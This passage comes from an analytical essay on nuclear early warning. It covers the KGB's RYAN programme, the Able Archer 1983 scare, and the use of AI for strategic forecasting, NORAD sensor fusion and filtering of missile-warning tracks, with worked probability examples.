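1. Headquarters told officers which signs to look for. From February 1983 it wanted a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new.
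2. Officers sent whatever matched. None of the political officers in London who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They filed reports anyway.
3. The reports left out the context and the exact source. In March 1984 London sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise that its officers had read about in a British newspaper. A junior officer prompted another urgent message after hearing a BBC report.
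4. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation. It put a story about a local campaign for blood donors into the database and praised London for it.
5. The leaders grew more worried, and headquarters asked for more.

The reports went into the database and added to the leaders' fears. The Board does not claim that the reports changed the model's score, and it is not obvious how a blood drive in Britain would affect a measure of Soviet strength relative to America's.

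Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that an attack is coming, and assumes that officers are twice as likely to send each report if an attack is coming as if one is not. Ten reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so an attack now looks about as likely as not. But if the officers would have sent the same ten reports in either case, the reports are not evidence either way, and the odds should still be 1 to 1,000. The analyst can discover this only by learning how the officers came to write the reports.

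It is uncertain how typical London was. Gordievsky, an important source for the whole story, served there, and the clearest examples date from 1984. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, remembered RYAN as "window dressing" and recalled regular reports that nobody was planning to bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days. Some officers may have sent alarming trivia while others sent only reassurance.

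The Board writes that RYAN lost its urgency in mid-1984. But East German files show that the KGB created a new division for RYAN in July 1984 and set aside 300 posts for the work. In April 1989, when the superpowers were already destroying missiles under a treaty, the KGB was still compiling monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack.

### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's satellite alarm, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year NATO tried a new procedure for sending release orders. It also sent messages moving imaginary forces from normal readiness up to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at general alert. According to the Board, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

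Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had to any earlier Able Archer. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces stood at thirty minutes' readiness around the clock. On 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters ordered its stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases.

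The Board concluded that the Soviet leaders were genuinely worried and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". It pointed out that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the preparations in secret, which would be odd if they only wanted to impress the West. The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for twelve years to have the report released, takes the report as proof that the war scare was real.

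American intelligence had judged otherwise at the time. A CIA analysis of December 1983, described by the National Security Archive, held that Moscow was playing up the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon. A national intelligence estimate of May 1984 noted that the Soviet Union had raised the readiness of only selected air units, and argued that it would have done much more if it had expected an attack. Fischer thinks the Soviet leaders were nervous but not "shaking in their boots", and cites private conversations as evidence. In 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, since they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo he thought the United States would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

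There is fairly good evidence that the Soviets feared an attack, but only weak evidence that they were close to launching one. The Board found it hard to gauge how deep their concern was. It suggested that the secret preparations were meant either for a pre-emptive strike or to give them a minimum ability to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. The second explanation accounts for the preparations just as well and assumes less. The Board also questioned whether the West would have detected larger preparations, which is a fair warning about the limits of intelligence but doesn't show that such preparations took place. Historians still lack the RYAN report for November 1983, and according to Jones, the text of the KGB's telegram about American bases has never come to light.

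NATO's officers did not respond to the Soviet alert. They had no guidance about what it might mean, and the Board thought they acted correctly "out of instinct". Washington did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise. It is hard to say whether earlier knowledge would have helped. NATO might have called off the exercise, or it might have put real forces on alert in response while Soviet officers were looking for signs that this was more than an exercise.

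### AI for strategic warning

Interest in this kind of forecasting has revived because computers can now read far more than the 200 KGB employees working on RYAN could. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) examined the idea in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for two research organisations, the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. They reviewed three years of literature, evaluated commercial tools, and interviewed officials, academics and companies. They concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, such as a coup or an invasion, or forecast what would follow.

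Models have improved a good deal since that study came out in April 2025, as it predicted. But better models will not remove two of the difficulties it describes. First, wars are rare and sometimes have random triggers, so there are few examples to learn from, and researchers have recorded past conflicts unsystematically. Second, events can depend on one person, who may be impulsive or deceptive, and whose intentions are hard to discover even with good secret intelligence.

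They see two promising uses. AI could track signs of conflict more accurately by drawing on more kinds of data. It could also list possible consequences immediately after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services usually neglect. Both are more modest than predicting an attack. The second is also safer, because the shock has already happened and analysts can check the AI's suggestions against what they know.

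Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that the American and British governments proceed in three phases. The governments would first agree on common standards for data, including data on leaders' intentions and grievances. Next, they would build several models whose outputs analysts could compare. Finally, they would build a single simulation and run it thousands of times to show how a conflict might break out. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that this would be expensive and require initial spending on equipment, data engineering, training and infrastructure. Sharing the work with allies could cut each country's costs but cause delays. Using contractors would save the governments some development costs but reduce their control.

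The second phase makes the most sense in light of RYAN, because analysts can learn from disagreement among several models, which they could not do with a single score. The simulation is riskier because its designers would supplement scarce real data with synthetic data, which would have to rest on assumptions about how wars begin. Running it thousands of times would show what follows from those assumptions but would not test them. The KGB's experts would presumably have approved of a simulation in which superiority led to surprise attack.

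Gaps in the data can also mislead. The Board noticed that when American analysts in 1983 had no intelligence about a Soviet unit's readiness, they assumed its readiness had not increased. Software makes the same mistake if it records "no information" as "no change". If a program directs satellites and analysts towards places that already look dangerous, more signs will turn up there partly because more satellites and analysts are looking. Designers could reduce this bias by collecting some data on a fixed schedule, whatever the warning level, and by storing each report with its original source and the request that prompted it.

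The Board wanted analysts to counter overconfidence by setting out each plausible explanation with a rough probability and, separately, the risk of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought that Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda. The possibility that the Soviets really feared an attack still deserved attention, because ignoring it could lead NATO to stage exercises that made a Soviet attack more likely. A program could present its forecasts this way, although somebody would have to supply the estimates of risk.

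### How much an accurate forecast is worth

Companies already sell forecasts to governments. Rhombus Power, an American firm with a $200 million Air Force contract, reportedly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That prediction is weak evidence of what AI adds, because the American government had already been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that one of the firm's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That record is hard to judge without knowing what the predictions were about and how easy they were.

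Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. But for an event that happens in one week out of a thousand, a program that always gives a probability of zero scores a nearly perfect 0.001 without ever warning anybody. Accuracy on common events also tells us little about accuracy on rare ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues also mention Raven Sentry, a tool the U.S. military used to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The Taliban attacked often enough for its users to compare many predictions with what happened, which nobody can do for nuclear war.

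Another problem is the low base rate of nuclear attack, meaning its probability before any new evidence is considered. Suppose the chance that an attack is coming in a given week is one in 100,000, and a program gives the alarm in 99 per cent of the weeks before a real attack and in 1 per cent of other weeks. Over ten million weeks there would be 100 real attacks and 99 correct alarms, but also about 100,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, although most people would call the program 99 per cent accurate. It would give a false alarm about once every two years, which might be tolerable if an alarm led only to a telephone call.

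### Acting before a launch

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that earlier warning gives leaders more time to deter an adversary, negotiate or prepare. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports this. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles before most of them were ready, so President Kennedy had days to consider his response, and he chose a blockade and private negotiation. A forecast can also calm a crisis. Rhombus told Politico that it had helped calm one between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, though it might have looked like it. This is the company's account of its own product, but the use is sensible.

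The same warning also gives leaders time to attack. Kennedy's military advisers urged him to bomb the missile sites. The New Republic warns that AI could strengthen such advice through "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before launch. The magazine traces the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the U.S. Army and Navy. A 2019 U.S. missile defence review treated such operations as part of defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that Russia and China would see them as a first-strike capability.

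Which of these effects wins depends largely on what a leader thinks a first strike would achieve. Let p be the probability that the enemy is about to attack, W the loss from waiting if the attack comes, and S the loss from the enemy's retaliation after a first strike. Leaving aside law, morality and the chance that diplomacy might still work, striking first looks better only if

pW > S, or p > S/W.

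If the enemy could retaliate with most of its weapons, S might be 90 per cent of W, and a leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of the attack. If AI could find most of the enemy's mobile missiles and submarines, S might fall to 30 per cent of W, and a much weaker forecast would seem to justify a strike. Better tracking of hidden forces could therefore be more dangerous than better forecasts. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has called the widespread use of AI to monitor other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising.

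The country under observation will also react, by dispersing its forces or shortening its launch times, and these precautions look much like preparations for war. The Soviet Navy had required its duty submarines to be ready to launch within four hours of an order, and between 1982 and 1985 it cut this to twenty minutes. In June 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, sent President Reagan a list of worrying Soviet activities, including civil defence work, call-ups of reservists and the conversion of tractor plants to make tanks. Casey told Reagan he was unsure whether Moscow was preparing for a crisis or trying to influence events in the United States. The Board later interpreted much of this activity as a response to fear of an American attack.

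## NORAD's Pathfinder and the combined sensor picture

While RYAN's officers tried to learn what a government intended, NORAD has the more concrete task of knowing what is in the air over North America. Besides ballistic missiles, it must track bombers and cruise missiles, which can also carry nuclear weapons and can fly too low for the large early-warning radars to follow well. To find them, NORAD depends on hundreds of military and civilian sensors, whose data used to go into systems that could not exchange it. Pathfinder, which began in 2019, was an attempt to combine this data using machine learning.

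### The gyrocopter and the prototype

In 2015 a man flew a gyrocopter, a very small aircraft with an unpowered rotor, through the restricted airspace around Washington and landed in the middle of the city. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, says in Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) that several systems monitored that airspace but none detected him on its own. NORAD later ran the recorded data from that day through Pathfinder, and the gyrocopter was easy to find.

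Combining data from several sensors can reveal an object that each sensor missed on its own, because faint signals add up. Suppose clutter produces a faint return on a radar in a given patch of sky one time in ten. No operator would act on one such return. But if three radars have independent errors, clutter would produce a return on all three in the same patch only one time in a thousand.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, ran Pathfinder. In September 2019 it chose two firms from about fifty bidders. Kinetica supplied a database built for fast analysis and Raven Black supplied the cloud computing, at a total cost of about $3.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A year later the Air Force placed an $8 million order to turn the prototype into a working product. The $100 million reported for the contract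 is the most the Air Force could spend over five years. Canada contributed about $5 million for 2021, Janes reported.

The prototype took in live radar data, aircraft position broadcasts, flight plans and weather data. A single feed could produce 400 to 500 million records a day. NORAD's staff already had access to this information but had to search the files by hand. Kinetica's software used the accumulated records to work out which activity was normal, and learning algorithms filtered out weather and clouds. By early 2021 Pathfinder could combine data from more than 300 sensors.

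The developers tested Pathfinder on past incidents that NORAD had failed to handle, and the prototype alerted staff where the older systems had not. They also tried it in a military exercise in September 2020 and found that existing radars could pick up small drones. These results are encouraging, but the testers knew that the replayed incidents contained something to find. A program that raised many false alerts would also have caught the gyrocopter. To judge Pathfinder, outsiders would need to know how many false alerts it gave on ordinary days, and NORAD has not published that number.

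The evidence that Pathfinder saved time is weaker. Mike Brown, then DIU's director, told Air Force Times that crews have about 12 minutes to decide if they think an attack is coming through North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had "cut minutes off that". But Colonel Ross Morrell, who directed the program, had earlier told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had no figures to offer on whether it sped up the work. Brown may have had later data. A shared display could also plausibly save time, since VanHerck described sectors that had been passing data by telephone.

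The date Pathfinder came into regular use is unclear. VanHerck said in February 2021 that NORAD's sectors were using it. Six months later, BigDATAwire's *Preventing the Next 9/11 Goal of NORAD’s New Streaming Data Warehouse* (2021) described it as still in development. Both accounts could be true if the sectors had an early version.

### How sensor fusion works

Public accounts describe Pathfinder as matching feeds to one another and turning them into tracks, but do not give its algorithms. The standard textbook method has five steps.

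The software first aligns all readings in time and position. A long-range radar might turn once every 12 seconds, and an airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 3 kilometres in that time. Two perfect radars will report different positions if they detect it at different moments. The software uses the aircraft's estimated speed to work out where each radar would have placed it at a common moment. It also converts each radar's measurement of distance and direction into shared coordinates. Even a 0.2-degree error in an antenna's alignment misplaces an object 300 kilometres away by about a kilometre.

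Next, the software decides which readings belong to the same object. Suppose radar A places something 100 kilometres along an air route, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 kilometre, and radar B places something at 103 kilometres, with a typical error of 2. A common test divides the gap between the readings by the gap one would expect from the errors:

d = |x_A − x_B| / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) = 3 / √5 ≈ 1.3.

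If the limit is 3, the readings pass and the software treats them as one aircraft. Matching readings gets harder when objects fly close together. If two radars each report ten objects, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them, and a wrong pairing can merge two aircraft into one or create one that does not exist.

The software can then estimate the position. It weights each reading by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its typical error. Radar A's weight is 1 and radar B's is ¼, so

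x = (1 × 100 + ¼ × 103) / (1 + ¼) = 100.6 kilometres.

The typical error of this estimate is 1/√(1 + ¼), or about 0.9 kilometres, slightly less than that of radar A alone. To follow the aircraft over time, the software predicts its position at the next sweep and treats the prediction as another noisy reading, with its own weight. The Kalman filter, which engineers have used for tracking since the 1960s, is based on this idea and does not require machine learning.

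The fourth step is identification, in which the software looks for a flight plan or a broadcast position that matches the track. If it finds none, the object might be a bomber, a smuggler, a balloon or an airliner with a broken transponder. Learning algorithms can help by comparing the track with millions of earlier ones. They are also used to sort missile tracks, which raises separate problems.

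Finally, the software has to show people how uncertain the result is, for instance by drawing an ellipse around the likely position. The arithmetic alone can be misleading. Suppose radar B had reported 112 kilometres instead of 103. The weighted average would be 102.4 kilometres, and its stated error would still be 0.9, because the formula for the error ignores how far apart the readings are. An officer would see a precise-looking position where neither radar had detected anything. The test in the second step should prevent this, but only if the designers chose to display the conflict it finds. Here d is about 5.4, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in ten million pairs, so either there are two objects or one of the radars is wrong.

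### The balloons of February 2023

The fusion software depends on the readings that reach it, and radar operators discard most of what a radar picks up. They can set a speed below which the system ignores an object, using what VanHerck called "velocity gates". FlightGlobal reported that there were also filters for size and altitude, and that all of these settings were meant to keep wildlife and clouds from setting off alerts. Glesby and Lackenbauer's *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (2025) reports that, as a result, NORAD did not routinely analyse up to 98 per cent of its raw radar data. That figure is a share of the data, not of aircraft, and most of the unanalysed data presumably came from birds and weather.

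The filters made sense for finding bombers and missiles, but they also hid balloons. Chinese balloons had come near Texas, Florida, Hawaii and Guam between 2016 and 2020, and NORAD learned of them from intelligence agencies because its own sensors had missed them. On 27 January 2023 another American command told NORAD about a balloon north of the Aleutian Islands. The balloon, about 200 feet (60 metres) tall, drifted over Alaska and western Canada to Montana, where the Air Force keeps nuclear missiles in silos. VanHerck judged that it posed no physical threat, and commanders advised President Biden not to bring it down over land. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. China said it was a weather airship that had blown off course.

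NORAD then changed its filters to let through slower and smaller objects. Within eight days of the first shootdown, American fighters had destroyed three more.

- On 10 February an F-22 shot down an object about the size of a small car off northern Alaska, at 40,000 feet. Searchers found no debris, and its origin is still unknown.
- On 11 February another F-22 shot down a cylindrical object over the Yukon, also at 40,000 feet. Glesby and Lackenbauer find it most likely that this was a hobby balloon from a club in Illinois. The balloon cost less than $100, was on its seventh trip around the world, and sent its last signal off south-western Alaska. The missile cost about $400,000. Searchers found no debris here either, so the identification is unproven.
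- On 12 February an F-16 shot down an octagonal object over Lake Huron, at about 20,000 feet, with its second missile after the first had missed. Debris that washed ashore probably came from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment.

The Lake Huron object was difficult even to track. NORAD's radar had first picked up what was probably the same object over Alberta the previous afternoon. Fighters searched for it and found nothing, the radar lost it, and NORAD recorded the contact as an anomaly. Overnight it reappeared intermittently over Montana, then Wisconsin and Michigan.

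American officials said they shot down the three objects because the objects were at altitudes where they could endanger airliners, and because nobody could rule out that they were collecting intelligence. These reasons were reasonable and did not depend on the objects being hostile, but the officials had little idea what they were shooting at. The wider filters had helped to detect the objects but not to identify them.

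The change in radar settings also made it seem that something new was happening. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said on 13 February that the four objects showed "some sort of pattern" and that he doubted it was a coincidence. He was right to doubt it, but the cause was probably the new settings. Biden said three days later that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects. In a worse crisis, leaders who did not know about the new settings could have mistaken the same sightings for the start of an attack.

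Pathfinder's role in the episode is not public. VanHerck had promoted it two years earlier as a way to use data that NORAD had been throwing away, and its developers knew that the radars could detect small, slow objects. Either the velocity gates had already filtered the data before Pathfinder received them, or Pathfinder's own filters removed the balloons. In both cases, somebody had to decide in advance what counted as noise. A learning algorithm also filters out noise, using criteria derived from its training data, and users may find those criteria harder to discover than a speed setting.

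### A newer system for the air defence sectors

In October 2023 the Air Force began replacing the software in NORAD's air defence sectors, the regional centres that monitor airspace and direct fighters. The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month* reports that the new system, Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), can combine more than 750 radar feeds in one display. That is much the same job as Pathfinder's, but it is unclear whether CBC2 uses any of Pathfinder's software or whether Pathfinder still runs separately. By September 2024 every sector in the United States and Canada had CBC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024).

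Unlike Pathfinder, CBC2 also supports the choice of a response. In a news release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Eastern Air Defense Sector said that the system uses AI to help staff follow events and uses its data "to develop courses of action". For an air defence sector, these would include sending fighters to inspect an unknown aircraft. How much of this planning the AI does is not public.

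The sectors had the system before independent testers had assessed it. *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says that the Air Force's testers had planned an assessment for the 2024 fiscal year but postponed it "due to software immaturity". DOT&E also wanted a better plan for testing CBC2 against cyberattack, and expected to deliver its findings in a classified report in 2026. The Air Force did run its own tests before putting the system into use. Crews at the Western Air Defense Sector, for example, tried it in simulated and live missions. The main contractor, SAIC, advertises decisions "6X faster", but there is no public test to compare this figure with.

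### The plan of September 2026

DIU now wants AI to do similar work for missiles and objects in space. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026. The software would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated account of threats. DIU says existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, which is the pairing problem from the second step of fusion.

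Several of the requirements address weaknesses that Pathfinder and CBC2 illustrate. Each result must come with a confidence score, a record of where the data came from and reasoning that users can follow. Companies must document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that companies should also demonstrate gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems, a comparison that Morrell could not provide for Pathfinder. Peck describes the system as open-source, but DIU asks for open standards, which would let other systems exchange data with it even if its code remains secret.

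The display must show new data within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but also cope with bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute, roughly 200 times as much. Such bursts would probably occur when many objects appear at once, as in a large attack. Tests at the normal rate would therefore reveal little about how the software would perform during such an attack.

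DIU also wants the software to have both a display for operators and a fast connection that can "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Its alerts may go to an analyst who has to act on them, a person who supervises and can step in, or an automated process. If they go to an automated process, an error that an analyst might have caught could reach other software first.

So far this is a request, not a working system. In December 2026 DIU and the Space Force chose three companies to build prototypes for tactical command and control under the name Project Hydra, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026). It is unclear whether Hydra is related to the September request.

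### Does a fuller picture improve decisions in a crisis?

There is a good case that a combined sensor picture makes nuclear decisions safer. Officers who share one picture spend less time on the telephone establishing what each of them knows. If that shortens the assessment by two minutes, a leader has two more minutes to wait for confirmation. More sensors also make it less likely that one faulty radar or one gap in coverage will leave officers unsure what is happening. And a command that can detect cruise missiles reliably has less reason to fear an attack it cannot see coming.

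But a single picture can conceal disagreements like those that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If every command post drew on the same fused picture, a false attack in it would appear at all of them, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Nobody can watch eight screens well, so Morrell's plan to reduce them to one or two is still sensible for daily work, as long as officers can call up the separate sensor readings.

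To reduce this problem, designers could have the display show the fused track together with the readings behind it and flag any pair whose d exceeds the limit. The display could also mark a sensor that should have detected an object and did not, because a missed detection by a working radar is also evidence. The record of data sources that DIU requires would make these features possible. However, people may not have time to use them, and a clean display may give leaders more confidence than the data justify.

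A single confidence score would also hide differences in certainty between separate judgements about an object. The software may assign 99 per cent confidence to the object's existence and position and 60 per cent to its being a balloon, but have no basis for saying who sent it or why. In February 2023, position was the easiest of these to establish, and even that was hard. In a crisis, the decision would depend mostly on what the object was and why it was there.

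The other objection is that conventional and nuclear missions increasingly rely on the same data. Some of this sharing is well established. The infrared satellites that would detect an intercontinental missile also detect the shorter-range missiles fired in regional wars, and NORAD's commander is responsible both for air defence and for judging whether a nuclear attack on North America is under way. No public document shows that Pathfinder or CBC2 feeds the system that assesses missile attacks, so a direct link is an inference. But the trend is towards more connection. Kinetica planned to add land, sea and space surveillance to Pathfinder, and VanHerck called the program a model for the whole Department of Defense, which wants to link sensors and weapons across all the services.

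Sharing a network between conventional and nuclear missions is risky because an enemy might attack it for conventional reasons. Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, China disabled part of the North American air-defence network so that it could hit an air base with conventional cruise missiles. NORAD would lose some of the data it needs to detect nuclear cruise missiles, and it could not tell from the loss alone whether China was preparing a conventional or a nuclear strike. American leaders might suspect that the attack was the first move of a nuclear strike. An enemy that understood this might leave the network alone, but only if it knew that the nuclear mission depended on the network, and governments keep such details secret.

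Sharing data between air defence and nuclear warning also combines two approaches to software. The Air Force updates CBC2 every quarter and fixes problems as users find them. This suits air defence, where crews use the system every day and soon notice faults. The Department of Defense expects nuclear warning systems to be "rigorously tested and certified". If nuclear warning comes to depend on data from a system that changes every three months, testers will have to check repeatedly that an update made for one mission has not harmed the other. For example, a new filter that keeps drones off an air defence operator's screen might also remove a slow cruise missile from the data that reach NORAD's commander.

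Fully separate networks would avoid this, but they would cost more, and people would use the nuclear one so rarely that its faults might stay hidden until a crisis. A reasonable compromise is to share the sensors but keep at least one route that bypasses the common software and carries raw data to the people who assess a nuclear attack. The American command posts had such a route in 1979 and 1980. It would not have identified the balloons, but it would let officers see when the combined picture differs from the sensor data.

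## Machine learning for sorting missile tracks

Most of what missile-warning satellites pick up is harmless, as is also true of the radars that missed the balloons. Software joins the satellites' successive heat detections into tracks, but a fire or a sunlit cloud can produce a track too. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article for the Space Force command that buys the satellites, reports that crews follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

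These false alarms are false tracks, and very few become attack warnings like those of 1979 and 1980. The two figures together imply about five real events a month, which is too few to include every launch. There were more than 180 orbital launch attempts in 2022, about fifteen a month, and Russia was also firing missiles at Ukraine. The ratio probably describes a narrower class of event. Still, crews clearly spend much of their time on false tracks, and the Space Force wants machine learning to take over some of that work.

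### Northrop Grumman's filter

In 2022 a team led by Anita McCorvey, a civilian who manages the upkeep of the warning satellites, won $3 million in a staff competition for a project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The project's total budget was $5.4 million. Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, developed the software. The trade publication C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that the company planned to deliver it in early 2025, for use with the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS).

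The existing software still forms the tracks. Northrop's program then measures features of each track, compares them with what it has learned from earlier tracks, and estimates whether the track came from a missile. John Stengel, a director at the company, named speed, shape and altitude as examples, while Sodders writes of dozens of features. A missile under power climbs and accelerates, for instance, while a fire stays in place. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* adds that the training data are archived SBIRS tracks, real and false.

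The Space Force and the company describe the last step differently. McCorvey's team wanted operators to see fewer false events, but Stengel told C4ISRNET that when something does not look like a real missile, the software will still show it to the operator, who decides. Showing every doubtful track might help operators handle each one faster, but it would not reduce the number they see, and hiding tracks could hide a real missile. The design may do some of both, dropping the most clearly false tracks and labelling the rest.

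The only published test is a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks. According to Sodders, it showed that the software could remove 80 per cent of the false tracks without discarding any real event. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives the same figure for the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. The company's own page gives 70 per cent and does not explain the difference. An 80 per cent cut would reduce the crews' load from about 217 tracks a day to 43, and a 70 per cent cut would reduce it to 65. Even with the 80 per cent cut, there would be 240 false tracks for every real one.

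The strength of the "no real event" result depends on how many real events the study contained, which Sodders does not report. If the proportion was the same as in the live system, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones. A filter that discards 3 per cent of real missiles would have an 8 per cent chance (0.97⁸³) of discarding none of those 83. The developers may well have used many more real tracks, which would make the result much stronger.

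The 80 per cent figure also gives every false track equal weight. The tracks that software can most easily remove look nothing like a missile, and an experienced operator would dismiss them at a glance. The rare track that could fool a crew, such as the one that passed every Soviet check in 1983, is also the most likely to fool a classifier. The filter could therefore save a lot of work but hardly change the risk of a false warning of attack.

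The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by March 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it ever went into service. According to Space Operations Command, which then ran the warning satellites, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software on 23 September 2025 under a program called FORGE. A different company, SciTec, wrote that software. In its announcement, Space Systems Command promised better sensor processing and faster detection but did not mention Northrop's filter.

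SciTec says that its software uses machine learning on data from many satellites, and that the squadron's data processing moved completely to FORGE that September. Northrop's filter may have served for a few months on the old system, moved to the new one, or never entered service. The only documentation is a plan and one favourable study. The evidence that the present warning system uses machine learning is SciTec's description of its product, in which the company does not say whether the algorithms decide which tracks a crew sees.

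### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Northrop describes its filter as a *classifier*, a program that assigns each input to one of several known categories. Its developers train it on tracks labeled "real" or "false", and it learns which combinations of features go with each label. It then gives each new track a score between 0 and 1, and the action taken depends on whether the score passes a threshold.

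One way to set the threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that a track is a real missile, and let hiding a missile be M times as bad as making an operator check a false track. Showing the track is then the better choice if qM > 1 − q, that is, if

q > 1/(1 + M).

If M is a million, the software should hide a track only when the chance that it is real is below about one in a million. A study of 100,000 tracks is too small to show that scores are right at that level. This is a good reason for a filter to rank tracks by urgency and leave the unlikely ones at the bottom of the list, where an operator can still find them.

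Developers can also set the threshold by lowering it until every known missile in the archive passes. The system is then guaranteed to lose no real events among those tracks, so that result means little unless it comes from other tracks. If 83 real tracks set the threshold, the next one has a one in 84 chance of scoring lower than all of them. Sodders does not describe how the study chose its threshold or whether it set some tracks aside for testing.

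An *anomaly detector* needs no examples of missiles. It learns what normal data look like and measures how far a new reading departs from them. Take two features, speed and altitude, that normally rise together. If a is the number of standard deviations by which a track is faster than average, b the number by which it is higher, and r the correlation between the two, a common measure of distance from normal is

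D = √[(a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)].

If speed and altitude have a correlation of 0.9, a track that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in both has a D of about 1.5, which is unremarkable. A track that is just as fast but 1.5 standard deviations below the mean altitude has a D of 6.7, because the combination is unusual even though neither value is unusual by itself.

The threshold depends on how many alerts the crew can deal with. If the data follow a bell curve, about one normal track in a thousand has a D above 3.7. At 217 tracks a day, a threshold of 3.7 would give a false alert roughly every five days. A higher threshold would give fewer false alerts but miss more unusual objects.

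The difference between the programs matters most for objects unlike anything in the archive. Imagine a very simple classifier that uses only the speed v, in kilometres per second, and gives the score

1 / (1 + e^(−4(v − 2))).

A track at 3 kilometres per second scores 98 per cent. A meteor at 20 kilometres per second scores almost exactly 100 per cent, although no missile flies that fast. The program has learned that faster tracks are more likely to be missiles, and it applies this pattern far beyond the speeds in its examples. Deep networks with many features can fail in the same way, and their mistakes are harder to predict. An anomaly detector would flag the meteor at once but would not show whether it was dangerous.

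Designers can therefore run the detector alongside the classifier. If the detector flags a track as too far from the training data, the display can withhold the classifier's score and show the operator a notice that there is no basis for one.

### Finding a faulty sensor

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Software could also search sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to broken equipment, an idea Agahi takes from UNIDIR, a United Nations research institute.

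The second use works because a fault and an outside event usually leave different traces. If a satellite normally produces about 50 false tracks a day, random variation is about √50, or 7, so a day with 100 tracks is far outside the usual range. The extra tracks could come from wildfires, a war or a failing sensor. If the count from another satellite watching the same region has also doubled, the cause is probably on the ground. If that count is normal, the first satellite is more likely to be at fault.

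Engineers can also check sensors against objects whose position and brightness they already know. If every star in a satellite's view appears to shift by the same amount, the satellite is pointing in the wrong direction. A sensor can also fail by sending the same plausible numbers hour after hour. Software can catch this because real readings always contain some noise.

This kind of monitoring may be the least controversial use of machine learning in warning, and there is a current need for it. The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* describes a January 2026 Space Force report, obtained by Bloomberg, that warned of a "high probability" that serious defects in a new group of warning satellites would be discovered only in orbit. The agency responsible had 42 satellites in orbit at the time and wanted to launch 154. But a new satellite has no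 history, so a detector would have no record of its normal readings for comparison. If a sensor was defective from its first day, the detector could learn to treat the defect as normal, unless engineers first checked the sensor against known stars or another satellite.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose these programs work well, and the warning system as a whole rarely gives a false warning of attack. What an alarm proves still depends on the base rate, as it does with forecasts. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that a sensor detects an attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm on a day without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

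P(attack | alarm) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

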